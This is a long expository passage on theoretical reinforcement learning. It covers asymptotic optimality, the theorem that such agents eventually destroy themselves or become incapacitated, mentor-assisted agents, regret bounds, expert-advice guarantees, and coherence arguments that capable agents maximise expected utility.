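*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), an agent that achieves strong asymptotic optimality. Like BayesExp, Inq seeks information, but it never commits itself to exploring.

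Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m, each being the m-step plan that promised the most information when it began. At each step, it takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η · expected information },

where η is a constant. An expedition could have begun now or at any of the last m − 1 steps, so there are up to m of each length. The caps for length m therefore add up to 1/(m(m + 1)), and over all lengths they add up to 1. If Inq takes no exploratory action, it takes the Bayes-optimal one.

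To complete an expedition, Inq has to choose it afresh at every step. For a three-step expedition, the probability of that choice is capped at 1/36 per step, so Inq completes the expedition this way with probability at most 1 in 46,656. Cohen and colleagues accept that this looks inefficient, but if an agent committed itself to long expeditions, its value would collapse repeatedly.

The proof that Inq is strongly optimal relies on a prior with finite entropy, so the agent has only a finite amount of information to gain. Its probability of exploring therefore falls to 0. Because this probability depends on how much information Inq expects to gain, it can fall to 0 only once Inq expects to gain little from an expedition of any length. Inq then predicts the results of every plan of a given length almost correctly, including plans it isn't following. If its horizon stays bounded, these predictions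 are good enough for it to pick a nearly optimal plan.

How does this fit with the impossibility theorem?

| | Theorem of 2011 | Inq |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | deterministic | randomised |
| Environments | deterministic and computable | all computable, including random ones |
| Discounting | any computable discount function | bounded horizon, e.g. geometric |
| Strong optimality | impossible | achieved |

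The two results differ because of randomisation, not the horizon, since both cover geometric discounting. The 2011 proof relies on a step T after which the policy never takes "down" six times in a row. A deterministic policy must have such a step, because its value would otherwise keep dropping. A randomised policy can make each further "down" so unlikely that its value stays near 1/2, but still complete a run of six at some point after any given step. Replacing the random choices with a fixed list of random-looking numbers wouldn't work, since the agent's value would drop whenever the list was about to produce a run.

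The positive result may not hold if the horizon grows without limit, because Inq might never learn fast enough to keep up with its lengthening plans. Cohen and colleagues leave this case open but tentatively suspect that no agent can be strongly optimal in it.

A table in Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper lists strong asymptotic optimality as "impossible" and cites the 2011 theorem. That result is correct only for deterministic policies, the only kind the paper considers. The paper's conclusion that weak asymptotic optimality is the only possible nontrivial notion of optimality should also be limited to deterministic policies.

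More recently, *A Model-Free Universal AI* proved a slightly weaker property for an agent called AIQI, whose gap eventually falls below any margin ε chosen in advance. The theorem requires the agent's predictor to have a "grain of truth", which roughly means that it always gives the true course of events at least a fixed fraction of the actual probability.

Simpler forms of exploration fail in such a large class. If an opportunity appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, an agent that explores at step t with probability 1/t will, on average, explore at only one of them in its entire life, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Inq's exploration depends on what is left to learn rather than on the time step.

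Inq is uncomputable, so Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation in small grid worlds, where one cell gives a reward three times in four. On a 10 by 10 grid, it did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a 20 by 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp both did better than Thompson sampling. When the Thompson agent samples an environment whose reward is beyond its planning horizon of six steps, it wanders at random, while the other two head for unvisited cells. The experiment shows that seeking information can be practical, but it is little evidence about the limit theorems, since any of these agents would eventually find the reward.

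### Traps count as success

In the class of all computable environments, no Bayes-optimal policy and no computable policy is asymptotically optimal. The definition of asymptotic optimality also contains no prior, so the criterion passes both our tests if we allow uncomputable agents. If we allow only agents that someone could build, no policy meets it in that class, so it is vacuous again.

More seriously, the criterion compares an agent only with what is still attainable from its current position. In Hutter's two worlds, all actions are equally good from the second step on, so every policy is strongly optimal, including one that has just lost all future reward. Every policy is also strongly optimal in the combination lock once the agent has entered its code, however large the agent's regret.

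Lattimore and Hutter noticed this and thought it unavoidable for learning in environments with traps. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that "commits suicide" on the first step, receives a reward of 0 forever after, and is asymptotically optimal from then on.

Leike and Hutter add that an agent can reach weak optimality by steering into a trap, because acting optimally in a trap is easy. An agent that had learned to avoid a dangerous region would still have to find the best policy outside it.

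### The danger of trying everything

So the criterion doesn't penalise an agent for falling into traps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's 2020 paper shows that, under one assumption about the true environment, meeting the criterion even leads agents into them.

The assumption, called "No Heaven", is that the agent's value in the true environment doesn't approach 1, the maximum. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not for nearly all of its horizon.

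Under this assumption, they prove that for a strongly optimal agent and any event, with probability 1 the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed computable plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. For a weakly optimal agent, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning that such situations no longer make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

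The theorem's grim title comes from one event, the destruction of the agent. Either the agent destroys itself or a time comes after which it no longer has any real opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, since an advanced agent that can't even destroy itself has presumably lost most of its powers. They leave "destroyed" undefined because the theorem holds for any definition.

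The proof resembles the argument about "up" and "down". Suppose the agent tries some plan only finitely many times, say 17, although the situation for it keeps recurring. Another environment is identical to the true one, except that the eighteenth attempt leads to the maximum reward forever. The agent sees no difference between the two, so it never makes that attempt. Its value stays below 1 by the No Heaven assumption, while the best attainable value in the situation is 1, so the agent is not optimal in this second environment, which is computable and belongs to the class.

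A strongly optimal agent must therefore try every computable plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If a plan has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.7 per cent, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is 0.

Cohen and colleagues report that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but he worried that he might be missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. Leike and Hutter had already objected that BayesExp must take actions that, by its own estimate, will probably lose a lot of reward or be dangerous. Cohen and colleagues find that BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all try everything in this sense, even where the No Heaven assumption fails.

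How alarming this is depends partly on what counts as "incapacitated". The word includes an agent that people have locked in a safe room, where nothing it does can harm it, so the theorem can hold without any disaster. The theorem also sets no time limit, so destruction could come long after any period that matters. But where destruction remains possible, the theorem rules out an agent that explores thoroughly and still survives.

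AIXI may avoid this fate because it stops exploring, which Cohen and colleagues call reasonable. A Bayesian agent doesn't jump, because its prior gives flight a tiny probability and a fatal fall a large one. The child relied on the same kind of judgement. An asymptotically optimal agent can't, since it has to succeed in every environment of the class, including those where the next jump leads to heaven. We could exclude such environments from the class, but deciding which ones are too far-fetched is much like choosing a prior.

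Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, perhaps a human. Mentee acts on its own Bayesian judgement most of the time and defers more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor. If its horizon is bounded, its performance in the limit at least matches the mentor's, and the probability of deferring falls to 0. This guarantee also holds for any finite-entropy prior that gives positive weight to the true environment and the mentor's actual policy. The guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so Mentee may never discover a reward that the mentor is too cautious to look for.

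### Before the limit

People with different priors over a class of environments can all expect an asymptotically optimal agent to end up close to the best value still attainable under their own prior. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proves that if a policy's gap eventually stays below ε in every environment of the class, it also does so in any mixture of those environments. The converse is false, since AIXI is always optimal in its own mixture but isn't asymptotically optimal in some of the environments.

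However, this agreement holds only in the limit. An agent can follow any policy, however foolish, for 90 steps before switching to Inq, and the combined policy is still strongly optimal. With γ = 0.95, its initial value is within 0.01 of the foolish policy's in every environment, just as it was for the AIXI that obeyed a dogma for 90 steps. Most policies fail the criterion, but for each of them, another policy with nearly the same initial value meets it.

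The agents also rely on a prior until they have learned enough. If a Thompson sampler starts with the dogmatic prior, each draw has at most a 1 per cent chance of producing an environment other than the threatening one, so the agent obeys for an average of at least a hundred draws before it tests the threat. If the threat has all but a billionth of the weight, the average is at least a billion draws, and the agent follows each draw for a whole horizon. The convergence theorem applies to both priors.

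## Regret guarantees in environments that allow recovery

Regret compares an agent with the best policy from the first step on, so falling into a trap permanently counts against the agent. No agent can therefore achieve sublinear regret in every environment. Every policy has linear regret in at least one of Hutter's two worlds, so even a finite class of environments can rule out a general guarantee, as Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. The usual remedy is to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

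Suppose the combination lock immediately returns the agent to the start when the agent presses a wrong button, and stays open once the code is complete. The agent can then learn a code of ten symbols with at most ten mistakes, losing at most 55 steps in total. In the original lock, where a mistake was final, the worst-case regret over 1,000 steps was about 989 out of 990.

### Recoverability

Leike defines recoverability for general environments. Imagine one agent that follows the best policy from the start and another that does as much harm as it can until step t, then switches to the best policy. The environment is recoverable if the difference between the values they can expect from step t on approaches 0 as t grows. In symbols,

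sup over π of | E*[V*(history before step t)] − E^π[V*(history before step t)] | → 0.

V* is the best value attainable after a given history. E* averages over the histories that the best policy produces, and E^π averages over those that policy π produces. In Hutter's two worlds, the difference between the two averages is always 1.

Whether an environment is recoverable can depend on the discounting. Suppose the best policy earns 1 per step, but repairing a mistake takes ten steps without reward. With γ = 0.95, those ten steps account for 40 per cent of the agent's value no matter when the mistake occurs, so the environment isn't recoverable. If the reward at step t instead has weight e^(−√t)/√t, the effective horizon grows over time, and the ten steps account for about 5 per cent of the value at step 10,000 and 0.5 per cent at step 1,000,000. Leike notes that, roughly speaking, every finite-state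 environment without traps is recoverable if the horizon grows. A bandit is recoverable under any discounting, because pulling an arm has no lasting effect.

### From asymptotic optimality to sublinear regret

Leike proves that if a policy is asymptotically optimal in mean in a recoverable environment, its regret there is sublinear. The theorem has three conditions on the discount function:

- Every step has positive weight. Otherwise the agent could waste the steps that don't count.
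- The weights never increase with time. If they went up and down, the agent might accept large losses whenever the weight was low.
- The effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Otherwise exploring for a fixed share of the horizon could cost a fixed share of all reward so far.

The proof combines two facts. Asymptotic optimality means that the agent eventually gets nearly the best value attainable from its own position, and recoverability means that this position is eventually nearly as good as any rival's. From some step t₀ on, the agent's expected value is therefore less than ε below that of any rival, even one that has acted perfectly from the start. Leike then writes the undiscounted total reward as a weighted sum of discounted values, one for each starting step, and obtains

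regret after m steps ≤ t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + H · (1 + ε)/(1 − ε),

where H is the number of steps after which only a share ε of the discount weight remains. For a bandit with γ = 0.95, ε = 0.01 and t₀ = 10,000, H is 90 and the regret over a million steps is at most about 20,000, or 0.02 per step.

Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class, even if the class also contains traps. This holds for every prior that gives the true environment positive weight. If a dogmatic prior keeps AIXI on an arm with reward 0.1 when another has reward 0.9, its regret grows by 0.8 per step forever. So the criterion of sublinear regret in all recoverable environments excludes some agents without referring to a prior.

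However, the theorem doesn't bound t₀. A Thompson sampler with a dogmatic prior may need a billion draws before it tests the threat, and all the reward it loses in that time counts toward t₀.

No computable policy has sublinear regret in every recoverable computable environment. For any computable policy, Lattimore and Hutter construct an environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy chooses. This environment is recoverable, because a reward of 1 is always available at the next step, but the policy never receives it, so its regret is linear. A sublinear regret guarantee for an agent that someone could build must therefore cover a smaller class of environments.

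Recoverability matters even for an agent that knows its environment. Suppose it can choose between a reward of 0.5 at every step and a reward of 1 for 20 steps followed by 0 forever. With γ = 0.95, their normalized discounted values are 0.5 and 0.64, so an agent that maximizes discounted value chooses the second. Over m ≥ 20 steps, its regret relative to the first option is 0.5m − 20.

The converse of the theorem is false. As we saw, an agent that pulls the worse arm of a bandit only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on isn't asymptotically optimal in mean. But if the arms give rewards of 1 and 0, its regret grows only logarithmically, reaching 20 after a million steps.

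### How fast regret must grow

For smaller classes, theorists know how fast regret has to grow. In a bandit with k arms, the worst-case regret over m steps is at least of order √(km). To see why, suppose one arm is better than the others by δ. Finding it takes about 1/δ² pulls of each arm, which adds about k/δ to the regret, while not looking for it adds about δm. These amounts both equal √(km) when δ is √(k/m). With ten arms, √(km) is about 316 over 10,000 steps and 3,162 over a million, so the loss per step falls from about 0.03 to 0.003.

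In a Markov decision process, the agent also has to travel between states. The diameter d is the expected number of steps the quickest route takes between the two states furthest apart. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) notes that d is finite if and only if the process is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. With S states and A actions, the worst-case regret over m steps is at least of order √(SAdm). For 20 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 10, this is about 28,000 over a million steps, ignoring constants.

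The well-known algorithm UCRL2 guarantees regret of order dS√(Am), which for the same process is about 400,000. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) closes most of this gap with an algorithm called PMEVI. *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (2024) describes PMEVI as the leading algorithm and gives its regret as of order √(hSAm), up to logarithmic factors. The span h is the most that the starting state can change an optimal agent's long-run total reward. It can be much smaller than the diameter. If a worthless room takes 1,000 steps to reach but only one to leave, the diameter is at least 1,000, but an agent that starts in the room loses very little reward. PMEVI doesn't need the span as an input.

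All these bounds assume that the agent knows what the states are. Leike cites a result for agents that don't, but have a countable list of ways to summarise the history as a state. If one of these turns the environment into a suitable process without traps, regret of order m^(2/3) is possible. For a million steps, m^(2/3) is 10,000, while √m is 1,000.

Unlike Leike's theorem, such bounds hold for a given number of steps. A policy that acts foolishly for its first million steps can still have sublinear regret, but it can't meet a bound of 28,000 for those steps.

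### Prediction with expert advice

The guarantee for Steinhardt's horse-race bettor belongs to the theory of prediction with expert advice. In each of m rounds, the learner follows one of N experts, then sees every expert's loss, a number between 0 and 1.

A standard method is exponential weighting. Expert i starts with weight wᵢ, and the starting weights add up to 1. In each round, the learner picks an expert at random with probability proportional to its current weight, then multiplies every expert's weight by e^(−η · loss), where loss is that expert's loss in the round and η is a small positive number. Experts with high losses therefore become less likely to be picked.

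Let L be the learner's expected total loss and Lᵢ that of expert i. At the end, the sum of all weights is at least wᵢe^(−ηLᵢ), which is expert i's own remaining weight. Each round also multiplies the sum by at most e^(−η · learner's expected loss + η²/8), by an inequality due to Hoeffding. The final sum is therefore at most e^(−ηL + η²m/8). Comparing the two bounds and taking logarithms gives

L − Lᵢ ≤ ln(1/wᵢ)/η + ηm/8.

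With 100 experts, equal starting weights and 10,000 rounds, the best choice of η is about 0.061. Each term in the bound is then about 76, so the regret against the best expert is at most about 152, or 0.015 per round. This holds for every sequence of losses, including one chosen to mislead the learner.

If the experts start with unequal weights, the guarantee for each expert depends on its starting weight. The table uses the η that is best for 100 equally weighted experts over the given number of rounds.

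| Expert's starting weight | Regret bound per round, 10,000 rounds | Regret bound per round, 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.009 | 0.0009 |
| 1/100 | 0.015 | 0.0015 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.030 | 0.0030 |
| 2^(−1000) | more than 1 | 0.115 |

The starting weights are a prior over experts, but a bad prior does limited damage here. Cutting an expert's weight from a hundredth to a millionth only doubles the regret bound, and the added regret per round shrinks as the number of rounds grows. If the weights come from a universal prior, an expert with a 1,000-bit program may have a weight of about 2^(−1000). The bound for that expert is uninformative over the first 10,000 rounds but becomes informative over a million.

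AIXI can't rely on such a bound, because it never sees what would have followed from other actions. If the learner with 100 experts saw only the loss of the one it followed, it would face a bandit problem with 100 arms, and its worst-case regret over 10,000 rounds would be of order 1,000.

The guarantee is also only relative to the experts. If they are all wrong half the time, a learner that is wrong half the time has no regret. Adding experts doesn't solve this. If we add an expert for every possible sequence of m binary predictions, one of them is always right. But ln N becomes 0.69m, so the bound is 0.59m, which is worse than the 0.5m mistakes the learner could expect from tossing a coin.

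### When the environment reacts

The bound for expert advice concerns external regret, which compares the learner with an expert on the rounds that occurred. If the learner's choices affect later rounds, following the expert throughout might have led to different ones. Policy regret accounts for this by comparing the learner's total reward with what the expert would have earned by acting from the start.

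Policy regret can be much larger than external regret. Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 1. The opponent cooperates first and then copies the learner's previous choice. A learner that never cooperates earns 200.8 over 1,000 rounds, whereas always cooperating would have earned 600, so its policy regret is 399.2. But the opponent cooperated only once. Against its recorded choices, always cooperating would have earned 0.6, so the learner has no external regret. A learner using exponential weighting would learn to stop cooperating, since not cooperating earns more against either choice by the opponent.

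Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, explain that standard online learning lets the inputs depend on the agent's earlier actions but still judges the agent against the best policy on the same inputs. Kosoy describes a similar loophole in some methods that divide time into episodes. These methods compare the agent in each episode with the best policy from its current position, so falling into a trap counts only in the episode where it happens. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed for sublinear regret of this kind in sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter.

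Low policy regret is possible if the effects of past actions on the environment fade. The opponent in the example remembers only one round, so a learner that tries each strategy for 100 rounds at a time can estimate fairly accurately how well both perform. Leike's definition of regret is a form of policy regret because it compares the agent with a policy that acts from the first step. Asymptotic optimality evaluates the agent from the position it has reached, and his theorem relies on recoverability to connect this to regret.

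### Agents that ask a mentor

If the environment has traps, an agent needs a way to learn about them without falling in. It could, for example, hand individual decisions to a mentor. In Hutter's two worlds, the agent could let a mentor who knows the right first choice make it, and its regret would then be zero.

Kosoy proves a regret bound for an agent of this type. The agent has a finite list of N hypotheses, each specifying a Markov decision process and the mentor's behaviour in it. It uses Thompson sampling, but before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers plausible. If not, it lets the mentor choose, and that choice is evidence about which hypotheses are wrong. The mentor must never enter a trap and must choose a best action with at least some fixed probability, but may otherwise perform badly. Regret is still measured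 against the best policy, so the agent can learn to do much better than its mentor.

The regret is of order (1/(1 − γ))^(3/4), which is sublinear in the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ), and the agent needs the mentor less and less often. But the bound contains a factor of N^1.5. With 100 hypotheses, the bound falls to 0.01 per step only for a horizon of about 10²⁰ steps, even if we ignore the other constants. Part of this factor comes from a prior. Kosoy first bounds the average regret over N equally weighted hypotheses, and the regret under any one of them can be up to N times the average. Giving a hypothesis weight w therefore multiplies its regret bound by 1/w, whereas giving an expert weight w adds only a term proportional to ln(1/w).

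Plaut, Zhu and Russell use no prior over environments. They argue that low average regret isn't enough when one mistake can be final. An agent with a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe at each step loses little on average, but its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is about 1 in 22,000. They therefore consider an agent that can ask a mentor for help, and want its total risk to exceed the mentor's by an amount that approaches 0 as the number of steps grows. They prove that this is impossible in general unless the agent keeps asking at a steady rate. It becomes possible without steady asking if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, and if advice for one situation is nearly as good in similar ones.

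Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Their agent asks for help whenever its situation is too far from all those in which the mentor recommended the action it is considering. They measure a form of policy regret, in which mentor and agent start from the same state and then go their separate ways, and split it into two parts:

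- Action-based regret is how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's would be in the states the agent visits.
- State-based regret is how much worse those states are than the ones the mentor would have reached, if the mentor chose the actions in both.

External regret includes only the first part. Traps matter in the second part, which the proof controls by keeping the total risk of catastrophe low enough.

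Both the regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With one dimension, this is about 0.03 per step after a million steps, but with ten dimensions, reaching 0.03 takes about 10³³ steps. As Plaut and colleagues acknowledge, the agent must also measure distances between situations perfectly. Someone therefore has to supply a measure of similarity under which advice about one situation applies to similar ones, and that assumption partly takes the place of a prior.

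### Mentors in general environments

The Mentee agent matches its mentor in the limit in all computable environments, but Cohen and colleagues give no rate and warn that it could still destroy itself while acting on its own beliefs. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address the risk of self-destruction with a more cautious agent. It considers the most probable environments, adding them until their combined probability reaches, say, 95 per cent, then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. They prove, again without a rate, that its value in the limit is at least the mentor's, and that it asks the mentor less and less often. With suitable settings, it is also very unlikely to be the first to cause any event from a broad class.

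*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives a regret guarantee. Its agent resembles AIXI, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of −L, for some large L, although all actual rewards are between 0 and 1. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it expects little gain from trying anything new and considers a large loss possible. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value drops to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, for periods that slowly get longer. With γ = 0.95, I calculate that these random periods fill about a third of the agent's time around step one million and about 6 per cent around step one billion.

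They prove that the agent's value is at least close to the best mentor's on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. The bound contains the term ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true environment. A prior that gives the true environment little weight therefore raises the bound only logarithmically in 1/w, as in prediction with expert advice, and the effect per step shrinks with time.

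This comparison starts from the agent's own history, so an agent that had already fallen into a trap could still do well on it. A separate safety theorem covers events that a K-bit program can recognise. If L is at least 2^(K+C), the agent never causes such an event before a mentor does. The constant C depends on the reference machine, and adding 20 bits to C makes the required L about a million times larger.

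A large L also weakens the performance guarantee, which contains the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). For an event of only 20 bits, L has to be about a million even if C is 0. This term alone exceeds the largest possible shortfall for the first 10³⁸ steps. The agent may do much better than its bound, but the two theorems together give no useful guarantee on any realistic timescale. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may also miss achievements beyond its mentors.

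### What replaces the prior

Regret guarantees make the choice of prior less important by restricting either the environments or the comparison. Assuming recoverability has the same effect as using a prior that gives traps no weight. The assumption is easy to justify for a simulator that someone can restart, but much harder to justify for an unfamiliar environment, because the only direct way to find out whether an untried action leads to a trap is to take it.

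Comparing an agent only to a list of experts or to a mentor avoids claims about every possible environment. People with very different priors can agree that an agent will do nearly as well as a particular mentor, such as a surgeon, if they accept the theorem's conditions, but whether that is good enough depends on the surgeon's skill.

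## From undominated behaviour to expected utility: the argument about capable agents

Some writers on AI safety use admissibility to predict how agents will behave, not just to judge them. They argue that highly capable agents, whoever builds them, will resemble ideal Bayesian reasoners. With the complete class theorem as its main support, the argument has three steps:

1. A capable agent does not leave sure gains untaken, so it does not follow a dominated policy.
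2. Every undominated policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior.
3. A capable agent will therefore resemble an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Such a reasoner gives each possible environment a probability and each outcome a utility (a number for how much it values that outcome), and maximises expected utility.

Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, discusses a general form of this argument, which concludes that advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility. He credits Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky with inspiring it.

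Yudkowsky's version, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), uses the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. Suppose he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one life, and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three. Swapping the two would save two more lives and leave $900,000 to spend. If no such swap is possible, Robert's choices look as if he had put a price on a life, say $500,000, and bought everything that saved lives for less than that. Options too large for his remaining budget complicate this slightly. Yudkowsky extends the reasoning to uncertain outcomes, where an agent that avoids dominated strategies must act as if it multiplied utilities by quantities that behave like probabilities. He therefore presents probability as a result of the argument rather than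 an assumption.

### Bets and better policies

Many defences of expected utility rely on stories in which someone is exploited. One of Yudkowsky's describes what philosophers call a money pump. Someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He pays a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. He now has the slice he started with and is a penny poorer.

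A Dutch book does the same with bets. Suppose someone will buy or sell tickets that each pay $1 if a candidate wins an election. Her price is 30 cents for a ticket on candidate A, 30 cents for a ticket on candidate B, and 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if either wins. A bookmaker sells her the 70-cent ticket and buys the other two from her. She is 10 cents down, and whoever wins, the payouts on the tickets cancel out.

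Abram Demski, who wrote *Complete Class*, finds these arguments useful in practice but weak as foundations. They treat belief as willingness to bet and preference as willingness to pay, then criticise an agent for what it would lose in a hypothetical series of trades, even if it is never offered those trades. The complete class theorem applies to the decision the agent actually faces. If the agent's policy is dominated, we can point to a better one for that decision, which helps the agent instead of exploiting it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also counts the theorem in favour of expected utility, though with several reservations.

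### Do capable agents avoid dominated policies?

The first step ignores the time and computation needed to make choices. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a 2022 result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that always satisfy the axioms of rational choice. An agent with limited time may therefore be right to keep a policy that it could in principle improve. Yudkowsky replies that people would not be able to spot the lapses of a much more capable machine, so it would still look coherent to them.

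Small lapses are not the argument's main problem, because in finite problems an agent with small lapses is still nearly Bayesian. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, answering the online question *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?*, knew of no theorem about approximate coherence, but the separating-surface proof of the complete class theorem gives one for such problems. Suppose no other policy, including mixtures, improves on the agent's by more than 0.02 in every environment at once. Then, under some prior, the agent's average value is within 0.02 of the best attainable.

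### A rock and a genius

The second step applies to too many agents. As we saw, no policy dominates any other over all computable environments, so every agent avoids dominated policies, whether or not it is capable. A rock's behaviour fits a prior that assigns probability 1 to the environment rewarding keeping still, and a genius's behaviour fits some other prior, at least very nearly. Knowing that such a prior exists doesn't let us predict what the genius will do.

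Carlsmith makes the same point with an example he credits to Katja Grace. Stabbing a pencil into your eye is undominated if, in one possible world, gods will reward you as highly as possible for doing it.

A smaller class of environments would give the second step some content, but we would then have to justify that class, and the agent's capability doesn't justify it.

### Fitting a prior, using one, and having a good one

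Even in a small class, people often confuse three conclusions: that an agent's behaviour fits some prior, that the agent works by averaging over a prior, and that its prior is sensible. The theorem supports only the first, as three examples from earlier sections show.

| Agent | Behaviour fits a prior | Computes averages under a prior | Prior is sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | yes | no | no |
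| Statistician who has memorised "green: urn 1, otherwise: urn 2" | yes | no | yes, if the urns are about equally likely |
| AIXI with a dogmatic prior | yes | yes | no |

Yudkowsky distinguishes the price that Robert's choices fit from the way Robert makes those choices. If Robert accepts every option below $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, and there are no options in between, his choices fit a price of $510,000 as well as one of $590,000. He might consider it taboo to think about a price at all, and instead rearrange the budget until he can't find a way to save anyone else. Other theorems address the separate question of whether an agent needs a model of its environment to perform well.

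The prior that fits an agent's behaviour may also differ from what the agent believes. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a farmer cares only about apples. On a normal farm, planting apples yields ten apples and planting carrots yields none. On a weird farm, planting apples yields no apples and planting carrots yields five. If the farmer is 99 per cent sure that the farm is normal, the expected yield is 9.9 apples from planting apples and 0.05 from planting carrots. Planting carrots is still undominated, because no other option does as well on the weird farm. It is the best choice for someone who thinks the weird farm has a probability above two thirds, which this farmer doesn't. So the theorem shows only that some probabilities would make an undominated agent's choices optimal, not that the agent maximises expected utility by its own probabilities.

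### Options that an agent does not rank

Elliott Thornley raises a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems*. Maximising expected utility requires complete preferences, which means that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies, because the theorems people cite either are not about dominated strategies or do not prove that the agent's preferences must be complete.

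If someone is indifferent between two options, a small improvement to either one will make them prefer it. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this second kind of missing preference a preferential gap.

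The complete class theorem requires a number for the value of each policy in each environment. Without complete preferences, those numbers may not exist, and then there are no vectors to separate and no prior to derive. This objection doesn't affect the theorem in reinforcement learning, where the reward signal provides the numbers, but it matters when someone uses the theorem to predict what a capable agent will want. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agrees that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, but considers leaving out this assumption a benign mistake. Thornley disagrees, because completeness is a large part of what the argument is meant to prove.

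Thornley proposes a rule that would let an agent avoid money pumps without closing the gaps in its preferences. Suppose the agent prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, but can't rank either against B. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up with something worse than it started with. Thornley's rule is never to choose an option that is worse than one already turned down. An agent following it may swap A for B, but then refuses A−. He shows that the rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the coming offers, and it can plan ahead. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Petersen (2023) developed the idea into a formal choice rule that protects such agents from money pumps.

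Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He compared the objection to pointing out that a rock can't be dominated because it has no preferences, and asked for an example of a "powerful, future-steering thing" that is neither dominated nor viewable as Bayesian. Thornley replied that a rock does have complete preferences if we describe it as indifferent to everything. As his example, he offered an arbitrarily powerful agent with the preferences over A, A− and B described above. Yudkowsky asked what such an agent would do.

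Suppose, to adapt an example from that exchange, that an agent prefers one collection of fruit to another only if it contains at least as many apples and bananas, and more of one of them. On Monday someone offers it 2 apples in return for 2 of its bananas, and on Tuesday 3 apples for 2 bananas. Its preferences allow it to accept Monday's offer and decline Tuesday's. But it would then have the same number of bananas and one apple fewer than if it had accepted only Tuesday's. An agent that knows both offers beforehand can avoid this by accepting both, neither, or only Tuesday's. Each of these plans fits some fixed exchange rate between apples and bananas, so some utility maximiser would choose it.

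Both sides are therefore partly right. An agent that never wastes fruit acts as if it had an exchange rate, at least when it can divide or mix its options. But it may have no view about which of the three plans is best, so its preferences may be incomplete even though it avoids waste. One participant in *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* describes such an agent as roughly picking a utility function at random and then acting on it. Thornley cares about the difference because he hopes agents with suitable preferential gaps would let people shut them down.

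*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) identifies a drawback of incomplete preferences. Suppose a coin toss gives either 3 apples or 3 oranges. The average is 1.5 of each, so an agent that judges gambles by their expected contents prefers the toss to one apple and one orange for certain. Yet it may not prefer either 3 apples or 3 oranges to the certain option, in which case it prefers the gamble to that option without preferring any of the gamble's possible results to it. The paper proves that, over a rich enough range of options, an agent with incomplete preferences must either allow such cases or violate independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option never reverses a preference between them. This makes incomplete preferences less attractive, but it doesn't show that they lead to dominated choices.

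### A utility function for every behaviour

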